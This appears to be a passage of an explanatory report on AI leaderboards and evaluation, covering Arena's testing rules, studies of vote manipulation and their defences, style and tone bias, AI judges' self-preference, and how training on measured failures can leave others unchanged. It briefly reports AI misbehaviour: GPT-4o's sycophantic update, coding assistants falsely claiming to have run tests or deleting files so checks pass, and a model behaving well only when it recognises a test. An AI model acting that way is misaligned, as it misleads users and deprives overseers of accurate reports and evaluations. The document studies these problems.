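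These rules were still in force in late October 2026 under Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. It allows developers to test several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints", with no stated limit. Arena shares the results privately, and a developer can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. But once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or keep the score off the leaderboard.

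The two changes that Singh and colleagues considered most important were for Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, with a suggested limit of three. Arena has adopted neither, so a reader who sees a new model in first place still cannot tell how many versions its developer tested.

The policy also does not make clear whether Arena drops the old votes when it removes the "preliminary" label. If it keeps them, the selection bias fades but does not disappear. Arena can exclude old votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast from 1 July onwards, but gives no reason.

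The changelog also shows how a score can rise by accident. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Neither advantage is related to the quality of the answer, so in May Arena added a term for each to its calculation to keep them out of the models' scores.

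### How few votes decide first place

Even without private testing, a few votes can decide which model comes first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest changes to past votes that would put a different model on top. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, changes the most influential votes, and recomputes the ranking. The table shows how many votes they had to remove or reverse in five of their seven datasets.

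| Dataset | Comparisons | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena, text | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena, questions about images | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena, website building | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judgements | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball, top 50 teams | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

Three votes out of 57,477 were enough to change which model ranked first, mainly because the two leading models were almost level. The text dataset covers 64 models, with about 1,800 comparisons for each, so reversing three votes shifts a score by only a point or two. The basketball figures show that the same problem occurs outside AI, since any ranking has to put one of two near-equal competitors first.

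Oyarhoseini and colleagues also chose which votes to change with full knowledge of the data. Changing the same number of votes at random had almost no effect on the overall order, so a few careless voters would not matter much.

The team tried a stricter test, in which a lower-placed model had to overtake the one above it by enough that their margins of error no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many vote changes on average, though in several datasets changing fewer than 5% of the votes was still enough. Arena's rank spread, which takes these margins into account, is therefore a much safer guide than the bare rank.

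### Deliberate manipulation

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied how far someone could deliberately raise a chosen model's ranking. They added simulated votes or models to a public Arena dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. For ethical reasons, they did not try this on a live leaderboard.

A person who wants to promote a model can cast dishonest votes for it whenever it appears, and against its closest rivals when it does not. In one study, a method that calculated the most useful vote each time lifted models by up to 20 places with at most 10,000 extra votes, about a tenth of the dataset. A much simpler rule lifted them by up to 15. Many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes.

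Dishonest voting works only if the voter can tell which models wrote the answers, and the main results assume the voter can. In a separate test, the team identified open-weight models more than 80% of the time but did considerably worse with closed-weight models.

A developer can also influence the ranking by adding other models to it. Suppose model B wins 55 of 100 votes against model A, so B ranks first. If model C is then added, and loses to A in 80 of 100 votes but to B in only 60, A has 125 total wins and B has 115. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks models by total wins, so A moves into first place even though the votes between A and B haven't changed. Each additional copy of C widens A's lead.

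A model can rise on a leaderboard when copies of another model are added. This is a known weakness of the Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it, and earlier work showed that Bradley–Terry rankings behave in much the same way. Fleisig and colleagues built on that work and found that adding ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted one model from 19th place to 4th, though most gained between one and seven places. Ordinary releases can have a milder effect of the same kind. Including or leaving out a whole family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, moved some unrelated models by up to four places relative to each other.

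The third method needs no false votes. If a model is unusually good in one language or subject, its supporters can ask only questions of that kind and vote honestly. The model Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th when the team added votes on Hungarian prompts. The largest gain from chosen prompts was again 15 places, and some models moved after as few as 500 extra prompts. When the team combined chosen prompts with added models, one model rose by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places.

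These results probably exaggerate the danger to Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes. The team found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. An attack that took 10,000 votes in their dataset would take about 500,000 on the main leaderboard. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, are closer in size to the dataset and so easier to manipulate.

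Each kind of manipulation needs a different defence. Fleisig and colleagues recommend countering dishonest voting with verified accounts, limits on how many comparisons a person can view without voting, and checks for voters whose choices always help the same model. Arena already tries to block bots, and since September 2025 it has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. A group that spreads its false votes over many accounts would still be hard to catch.

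To stop developers from filling the ranking with models that raise a target model's position, leaderboard operators can refuse to accept many similar models at once and give less weight to wins by weak models. When the team tried this, the largest possible gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Honest votes on chosen prompts are the hardest to police, because no single vote is wrong. The team suggests sorting prompts into groups, by language for example, and giving each group equal weight, so that asking more questions in Hungarian would not give Hungarian more weight. But the protection depends on how the groups are defined. When the team sorted prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of language, chosen prompts still lifted models by up to 14 places.

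## What do human votes reward, and what do they miss?

A voter on Arena doesn't have to check either answer before choosing one. Most people can quickly tell whether an answer is friendly, well laid out and apparently complete. They can also tell whether it deals with their question, since they wrote the question. A false date in the fourth paragraph or a bug that appears only with unusual input is much harder to spot. Nobody can know when voting whether advice to quit a job will turn out badly.

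Voters often pick a winner even when there is little to judge. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. More than 1,000 of the prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", which most models answer in much the same way. Voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues regard these choices as arbitrary, though a slightly warmer reply may have decided some of them.

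*Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of crowdsourced and AI judgements, found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made the AI judges better at noticing errors, but did not significantly improve the crowd's judgements. The crowd probably missed many of the errors, because a separate mark for accuracy should have helped if people had seen them and merely given them little weight.

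### Style control

Arena's creators began correcting for appearance in August 2024, when LMSYS (2024) introduced a method called style control. Users had been asking why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four differences between the answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation. These were length and the numbers of headers, lists and passages in bold:

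$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

Here β is a model's strength, each z is one of the style differences, and each γ is the influence of that difference on voters. The difference in length is relative:

$$z_1 = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

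Suppose γ for length were 0.6, an invented figure. If models A and B were equally strong and A's answer was twice as long, the sum in brackets would be 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.2, and A would win 55% of the time. A model that always wrote twice as much as its rivals would gain about 35 points on the leaderboard's usual scale from length alone.

The program estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together from all the votes. It can separate them because the gap in length between two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. If A beats B mainly when its answer is longer, the program attributes the wins to length, but if A wins just as often when its answer is shorter, the program attributes them to A's strength. The resulting β values are the models' strengths with the measured style differences removed.

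In the 2024 results, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length mattered far more than the other three features.

The correction can also go too far. If a longer answer is better because it explains its reasoning, the calculation treats part of that real advantage as style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledged this and planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

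Those models are now old, but Arena still uses the method, with changes. In August 2025 it made the ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added terms for an answer's position on the screen and for models from the same company, which work the same way as the style terms. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) still described style control as a current correction in July, but Arena's changelog does not list the style features now in use. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

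### Tone and flattery

Style control adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. In April 2025 Arena tested two more, the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. A Gemini model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate that a 100-point lead would give. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them.

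When the ranking was adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped and Claude 3.7 rose. This suggests that voters liked the experimental Maverick partly for its cheerfulness. The raw win rates are weaker evidence of this, because better models may also happen to be more cheerful.

A cheerful tone does little harm in itself, but people may also reward a model for what researchers call sycophancy, such as agreeing with them when they are wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later said that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

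In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings.

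OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests, which it runs before users see a model, generally gave good results, but none of those that guided the release tracked sycophancy. In trials comparing the new version with the old one, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

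The user trials were a poor check on the new reward because both depended on what people liked at the time. If users enjoy agreement, training a model on their ratings will make it more agreeable, and the more agreeable version will then score better in a trial where users choose the version they like. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

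After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when other results look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

### Checking the facts

In July 2026, Arena introduced a version of its text and search leaderboards adjusted for factual accuracy. Arena randomly samples comparisons on its site and uses AI to break each answer into separate claims. It keeps the claims that someone could check on the web. For example, it would keep a claim about a president's age but not one about whether the president is doing a good job. A system of AI search agents then estimates the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified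 labels.

The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. The win is partial, and its size depends on the gap between the averages:

$$y = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B}{T}\right)$$

Here p̄ is the average probability that an answer's claims are true, and T is a constant that makes factual results vary about as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, averages of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B would give A 73% of a win and B 27%. An answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. A model therefore can't lose a factual comparison by making no checkable claims, though it may well lose the human vote.

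Arena then finds the set of model scores that best fits both kinds of result, by minimising a weighted sum of two Bradley–Terry losses and a small penalty that keeps the scores stable:

$$L = 0.75\,L_{\text{votes}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{facts}} + \text{penalty}$$

Arena says that a weight of 25% makes it almost impossible for an inaccurate model to reach the top. That weight can reorder models whose vote scores are close, but it is much less likely to reorder models that are far apart. Suppose only two models are on the leaderboard, and A wins 60% of the human votes but only 40% of the factual comparisons. Ignoring the small penalty, A's combined win rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%. Its lead shrinks from about 70 points to 35, and it would fall behind only if it won less than 20% of the factual comparisons. If A had won only 51% of the votes, it would fall behind if it won less than about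 47% of the factual comparisons.

By the launch, Arena had checked more than two million claims. Answers on the text leaderboard contained about five claims each, and 87% of the claims were true, which means roughly two false claims for every three answers. Arena describes its checking as "very pedantic" and says the average person would be less strict.

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Readers see the adjusted ranking only if they select it.

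Preference and accuracy scores had only a weak positive correlation. Nearly every company's models had become more popular with voters over time, but Arena found that only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still Gemini 2.5, released in 2025. A company's preference scores can therefore rise for a year or more while its models make false claims about as often as before.

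The adjustment also misses some errors. If a coding assistant says it ran all the tests when it ran none, no website can show that the statement is false. Arena gives this as an example of an error outside its definition of factuality.

### The case for human votes

Arena argues that rewarding style is not in itself a mistake, because a chatbot has to communicate well to be useful. A correct explanation is less useful if the reader can't follow it. A model that refuses every question never makes a false claim, but human votes keep it from ranking well on the adjusted leaderboard.

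The votes also come from people with their own reasons for asking. A fixed test can show whether a model solved a problem that the test's designers chose, but not whether a cover letter sounded like the person who needed it. Singh and colleagues found few exact repeats among prompts from one month to the next, so a developer can't do well just by memorising answers. But some questions return often. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of a question about how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Since July 2025, Arena has limited how many votes on its most repeated prompts count towards the ranking.

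Human votes are therefore good evidence of whether people find an answer clear and suited to their request, but weaker evidence of qualities that take expertise, time or knowledge of later events to judge.

### Replacing voters with AI judges

AI judges are faster and cheaper than people, and developers use them widely in tests and training. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. This is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answers 50% of the time, the model would choose them 85% of the time when acting as judge.

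Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that stronger models may show this extra preference for their own answers because those answers are better, not out of favouritism. Earlier studies could not settle this because they mostly used subjective tasks, which have no agreed right answer. Comparing AI judges with human voters helps somewhat, but voters overlook errors too, so a judge that disagrees with them may be right.

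A judge can also seem to favour its own answers when it just doesn't know the right ones. If it got a question wrong, it is likely to misjudge other answers to that question, whoever wrote them, so choosing its own wrong answer may not show favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) estimate that accounting for this could reduce the error in measurements of self-preference by 89.6%.

If a Gemini model judges a leaderboard contest that includes Gemini models, Google may gain places that human voters would not have given it. A developer that trains its model to score well with the same judge may fit it to the judge's preferences instead of its users'. Using judges from several companies makes the problem easier to see. In Arena's image experiment, the Gemini and GPT-5.4 judges differed on whether Arena's votes had produced a better model than the free alternative.

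AI judges, like human voters, are swayed by style. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. The judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy or safety.

In July 2026 Arena began showing automatic scores, called AutoEval, for models still waiting for human votes. It describes the scores as calibrated. If an AI judge contributes to these scores, average agreement with past votes would not rule out self-preference. Arena would also need to check agreement separately for models from the judge's own company.

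### Whose preferences count

Even an honest vote records one person's preference, and a leaderboard combines the preferences of people who want different things. About 30% of the prompts that Jung and colleagues examined concerned software development or AI, so developers' tastes carry a lot of weight in the overall ranking. Image rankings also vary by task. In January 2026, Qwen-image-2512 ranked 13th overall on Arena but sixth for portraits.

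An overall lead can hide a large disagreement between groups of voters. Suppose 70% of votes come from English speakers, who choose model A over model B 60% of the time, and the rest from speakers of other languages, who choose A only 35% of the time. A wins 52.5% of all votes and is rated about 17 points higher, although the second group clearly prefers B.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, looked for such disagreements in Arena's public votes. They grouped voters by the language of their prompts, the only identifying detail in the data. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two different groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would disagree about which model was better. For the five most disputed pairs, the groups would disagree 42% to 47% of the time. For example, Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall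 than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini was much more popular among people writing in languages other than English.

Preferences can even go round in a circle. In one of the paper's invented examples, Spanish-speaking voters prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, each by 80% to 20%. No ranking can match all three results. A maximal lottery, a method from the theory of voting, gives each model a probability instead of a rank:

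$$p^* = \arg\max_p \min_q \; p^\top M q$$

Each entry of M is the share of votes that one model wins against another minus the share it loses, so a result of 80% to 20% becomes 0.6. The formula finds the set of probabilities p that does best against its toughest opponent q, which may be one model or a mixture. In the Spanish example, each model gets a probability of one third. Against model 1, the lottery is equally likely to pick model 1 (a tie), model 2 (−0.6) or model 3 (+0.6), so its average score is zero. No opponent can beat the lottery on average. If one model beats all the others, as model 1 does among the example's English speakers, the lottery always picks it.

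This deals with circular preferences but can still overlook a minority. When Khalaf and colleagues pooled all the Arena votes, the maximal lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro every time, even though that model did considerably worse in some languages. They therefore proposed a "robust lottery", which also considers different mixes of language groups and maximises the result under the worst one:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \min_q \; p^\top M q$$

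Here 𝓜 is the set of vote margins that the different mixes would produce. When every mix was allowed, the robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes that Khalaf and colleagues had held back for testing, it raised the worst-served group's win rate and modestly lowered those of the best-served groups.

A company that needs a single model can't deploy a lottery, and if all its customers speak Polish, it would learn more from a ranking based on Polish prompts. The robust lottery is more useful to someone who serves many kinds of people and can offer several models. The lottery's results also depend on how people are grouped. Grouping them by language, for example, will not reveal a disagreement between programmers and novelists who all write in English.

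## Why can training on measured categories leave other behaviour unchanged?

Every evaluation scores some kinds of behaviour and leaves out the rest. Suppose a test of coding assistants measures how often a model falsely claims to have run checks, but not how often it deletes files without permission. If a lab trains its model until the false claims become rare, unauthorised deletions may also become rarer, perhaps because the model has become more careful in general. They may instead stay as common as before, or increase, for example because the model now runs the checks and deletes files that make them fail.

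How training affects unmeasured behaviour depends on whether that behaviour relies on the same parts of the model as the measured behaviour and, if so, whether the changes that improve one also improve the other. The test score would rise equally in all three cases, so evaluators can't use it to tell them apart.

### How much a score can leave out

Suppose a model has ten types of failure, each of which occurs in 2% of sessions. In 1,000 sessions, that makes 20 failures of each type and 200 in all. An evaluator measures three of the types, and the lab trains the model until each of them occurs in only 0.5% of sessions. Measured failures fall from 60 to 15, or by 75%. The total depends on the other seven types:

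| Rate of each unmeasured type after training | Measured failures | Unmeasured failures | All failures | Change in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5% | 15 | 105 | 120 | −40% |
| 2% (unchanged) | 15 | 140 | 155 | −22.5% |
| 2.5% | 15 | 175 | 190 | −5% |

The lab could truthfully report a 75% fall in every row even if the unmeasured types rose to about 2.6% each, which would cancel the whole gain.

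The test also becomes less informative as the model improves on it. The measured types made up 30% of all failures before training and, if the other types haven't changed, make up about 10% afterwards. Fixing every remaining measured failure would then remove only 15 of the remaining 155 failures.

### The effect of one training step

Labs train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, in many small steps. Let m be a measured failure rate and u an unmeasured one. The gradient ∇m lists how fast m would rise if each parameter increased. To lower m, a simple training step subtracts η∇m from the parameters, where η is the step size. The effect on the unmeasured rate is approximately:

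$$\Delta u \approx -\eta\,(\nabla u \cdot \nabla m)$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the changes that lower m also lower u. If it is negative, they raise u. If it is zero, u stays about the same, either because the two rates depend on different parameters or because the effects cancel out.

In a model with only two parameters, a step size of 0.1 and ∇m = (0.4, 0.3), one step lowers m by 0.1 × (0.4² + 0.3²), or 2.5 percentage points. If ∇u is (0.1, 0.2), the dot product ∇m · ∇u is 0.1 and u falls by one point. If ∇u is (−0.3, 0.4), the dot product is zero and u doesn't change. If ∇u is (−0.2, 0.1), the dot product is −0.05 and u rises by half a point.

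Researchers use this formula in practice. *GRACE* (2026) derives it as a way to choose training data. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes a method that treats a negative product as a conflict between tasks and removes the conflicting part of the gradient.

A training step on real text can shift unrelated behaviour much more than a step in a random direction would. In a model with billions of parameters, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so moving along one has almost no effect on behaviour that depends on the other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how the first training step would shift an open model's preference between harmful and harmless answers to unrelated questions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the alignment between the training direction and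 the direction that changes this preference was about 0.02 for real text and 0.000003 for a random direction. Ordinary chat data pushed the model towards the harmful answers slightly more than code with security holes did.

Nadaf also checked whether the first step predicted later changes. Across 75 groups of prompts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts over 375 training steps. This strongly supports the formula, but the correlation arose mostly because some prompts were easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. The result also comes from a single model.

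The training method also affects how much other behaviour changes. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy example answers. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) models the gradients from different tasks as sharing a large component, so training on one task also changes behaviour on the others. Many forms of reinforcement learning instead compare several outputs for the same prompt and weight each output's gradient by how far it scored above or below the group's average. These weights add up to zero, so any component common to all the outputs cancels. With weights of 1, 0 and −1, a shared component of 5 contributes 5 + 0 − 5 = 0. If the remaining parts of the gradients are only weakly related across tasks, reinforcement learning should change other behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning does, whether for better or worse.

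### Why the formula fails over long training

A gradient describes the model only at its current parameters. For a single step, *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) gives a limit on the error:

$$|\text{error}| \le \tfrac{1}{2} L \eta^2 \lVert G \rVert^2$$

Here G is the direction of the update, and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. Halving the step size cuts the limit to a quarter. But a training run may take thousands of steps, and by the end the product of the gradients can be very different from its starting value.

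The formula also implies a symmetry that real training often lacks. The product ∇u·∇m is the same in either order, so a step that trains maths should affect coding as much as an equal step that trains coding affects maths. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) cites several studies of reinforcement learning in which the benefit went mainly in one direction, or the result depended on which subject was trained first.

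Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how training can do harm even when the product starts at zero. They assume that a safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, depends on a few sensitive directions in which small parameter changes do a lot of damage. Training on maths at first moves at right angles to these directions. As the parameters change, however, so does the maths gradient, and the path can bend towards the sensitive directions. If t is training time, γ is the strength of the bending and λ is the sensitivity, then:

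$$\text{drift} \propto \gamma t^2, \qquad \text{damage} \propto \lambda\,\text{drift}^2 \propto \lambda \gamma^2 t^4$$

Training for twice as long would then do sixteen times the damage. The proof covers only early training and requires γ to be above zero. The argument depends mostly on that requirement, since without any bending nothing would cause the model to drift.

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, for example, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The table shows the model's test scores after each stage.

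| Test | After code | After maths | After question answering | After creative writing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | 52.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| Maths | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.7 |
| Question answering | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 |

Training on question answering hardly changed the scores for code and creative writing but erased nearly all of the gain in maths. Ding and colleagues also report that training on code had helped with maths. Training on one category can therefore improve some categories, worsen others and leave others almost unchanged within the same model.

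The gradients for maths and question answering were almost at right angles across the model as a whole, though the team measured this in a separate run that trained all four subjects together. Within the model, the gradients conflicted in some parts and agreed in others. Training on the two subjects mostly changed different neurons, the model's small computing units, but both subjects often used the same neurons. Small changes made for question answering could therefore disrupt maths. When the team undid a selected part of those changes, the model recovered 57% of the lost maths accuracy.

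A product near zero is therefore weak evidence that other behaviour is safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly concludes that harmless training data can weaken refusals even when no example directly conflicts with them.

### When rewarding one task harms another

Economists have studied a similar problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

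Whether they do depends on how the tasks interact. Let B₁ be the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ the value of a little more effort on thinking skills. Let k be the effort on thinking skills that a teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. If the school can measure basic skills perfectly but thinking skills not at all, the best reward for basic skills is:

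$$\alpha = B_1 - kB_2$$

Suppose both kinds of effort are worth 10 per unit, and teachers give up k units of effort on thinking skills for each unit they add on basic skills. If k is 0.5, the reward for basic skills should be 5. If k is 1, the tasks compete completely and the school should offer no reward. If teaching basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, k may be −0.5, and the reward should rise to 15 because it encourages both.

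Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even when one task is easy to measure. In their example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. If the work is worthless without care, and time spent on speed is time not spent on care, any bonus for speed makes the builder stop being careful. The proof assumes that the builder would do some work without a bonus.

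*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies a similar idea to AI. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a goal that includes only some of them. One example is a website that recommends content. Its owners value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but optimise only the first two. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

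Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and well-being both start at 7, for a total value of 16. As the machine raises revenue and engagement, the other two have to fall. The total value peaks at 20, when all four reach 5. But the machine is optimising only revenue and engagement, so it keeps raising them. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total value of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

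Under the general theorem's strict assumptions, optimising any fixed, incomplete goal eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. More of any attribute must be better for people but must also use up more of the shared limit. The machine must optimise its goal completely. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad. At least one attribute missing from the goal must be able to fall very low.

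### Do language models face the same trade-off?

Some of a language model's behaviours do compete. A model can't both refuse a request and fulfil it, so training it to refuse dangerous requests more often may make it refuse some harmless ones that look similar. In an answer of fixed length, more warnings leave less room for explanation.

A lab with a fixed number of training steps also has to divide them among tasks. Tasks can need different step sizes too, as *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) describes. In one experiment, the gradients for simple arithmetic were up to 5.7 times as large as those for other maths tasks, so the model trained on arithmetic as if its step size were up to 5.7 times as large. Lowering the step size for every task to keep training stable would leave the other tasks with too little training.

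But a model that learns not to invent test results doesn't use up a limited capacity to leave files alone, the way teaching one subject uses up a teacher's hours. When Ding and colleagues trained a separate model on each of their four subjects, 77% to 89% of the parameters barely changed. A habit such as checking before acting could improve both behaviours, which corresponds to a negative k.

Labs also usually stop training before they have fully optimised a score, and they often penalise a model for moving too far from its original version. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine keeps every attribute omitted from its goal constant, gains on that goal are real gains. The penalty roughly approximates this condition, but labs usually calculate it on the training prompts, so behaviour on other prompts can still change.

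The economic theory arguably fits labs better than it fits their models. If customers and investors reward a leaderboard score, engineers, who have limited time, may spend less of it on problems that the leaderboard doesn't measure. Those problems would then stay as they were, even if the model could easily have improved on them as well as on the measured ones.

### Other ways a measure can fail

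A measure can also mislead when nothing competes for a shared resource. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest person is probably not the best player. A lab that releases the highest-scoring of 27 variants has the same problem, because luck contributes to the top score. Selecting this way usually inflates the score without making the model worse.

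In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which the measure worked. The overdecorated pictures in Arena's image experiment are an example, because the reward model had learned from more ordinary ones.

Causal Goodhart occurs when changing the measure doesn't change what people care about. For example, informative answers are often longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains, training can then produce longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a version of this in which students' results on two tests are related, but the relation may weaken if a teacher trains general test-taking skills. Similarly, training a model to lower its measured failure rate may turn that rate from a good guide to its other failures into a poor one.

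In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose goals differ from the evaluator's exploits the measure. The agent could be a lab that submits a special version of its model for evaluation or, in principle, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

How bad these effects get depends partly on how large the gap between the measure and the goal can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the strong form is more likely when very large gaps are fairly common, because the highest scores may then come mostly from errors in the measure.

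### Hidden tests, rotating categories and broad sampling

Keeping a test secret works best against adversarial Goodhart, since a lab can't exploit a measure it doesn't know. To reveal neglected behaviour, the evaluator has to hide both the questions and the categories they cover. If a lab knows that a test covers false claims, it can train on false claims in general and do well on questions it has never seen.

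If a test is secret, outsiders can't check whether it is sound, and labs don't learn what to fix, which is awkward for an evaluator that sells them detailed feedback. Secret prompts also leak, because a lab that runs its model on its own computers receives them.

An evaluator can also change the measured categories regularly. In the example with ten failure types, measuring three at a time would cover them all in four rounds. If the lab cut each type to 0.5% of sessions and every gain lasted, total failures would fall from 200 to 50 per 1,000 sessions.

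Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the goal over time can guarantee steady improvement, but only if people always pick the attributes that currently matter most and update the goal before the machine has moved too far. The machine must also sacrifice attributes left out of its goal only where doing so helps that goal. Without this last condition, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately. An evaluator would have to know which unmeasured failures matter most, which is hard to learn without measuring them.

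Earlier gains may not last either, as the fall in maths scores showed. A short return to maths training raised the score from 57.7 to 66.0 with little effect on the other subjects, so evaluators should revisit old categories, although this means scores from different rounds are no longer directly comparable. Some new questions may also repeat old ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 9% of the prompts from December 2024 returned in January, counting close paraphrases.

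The most direct approach is to count every failure in a random sample of real sessions. In the ten-type example, 1,000 sessions before training and 1,000 after would usually be enough to detect the fall from 200 failures to 155. But detecting a fall in one type from 2% to 1.5% would take about 11,000 sessions each time, and rare failures would need far more. Someone also has to recognise every kind of failure, including those nobody expected, and users have to allow evaluators to read their sessions.

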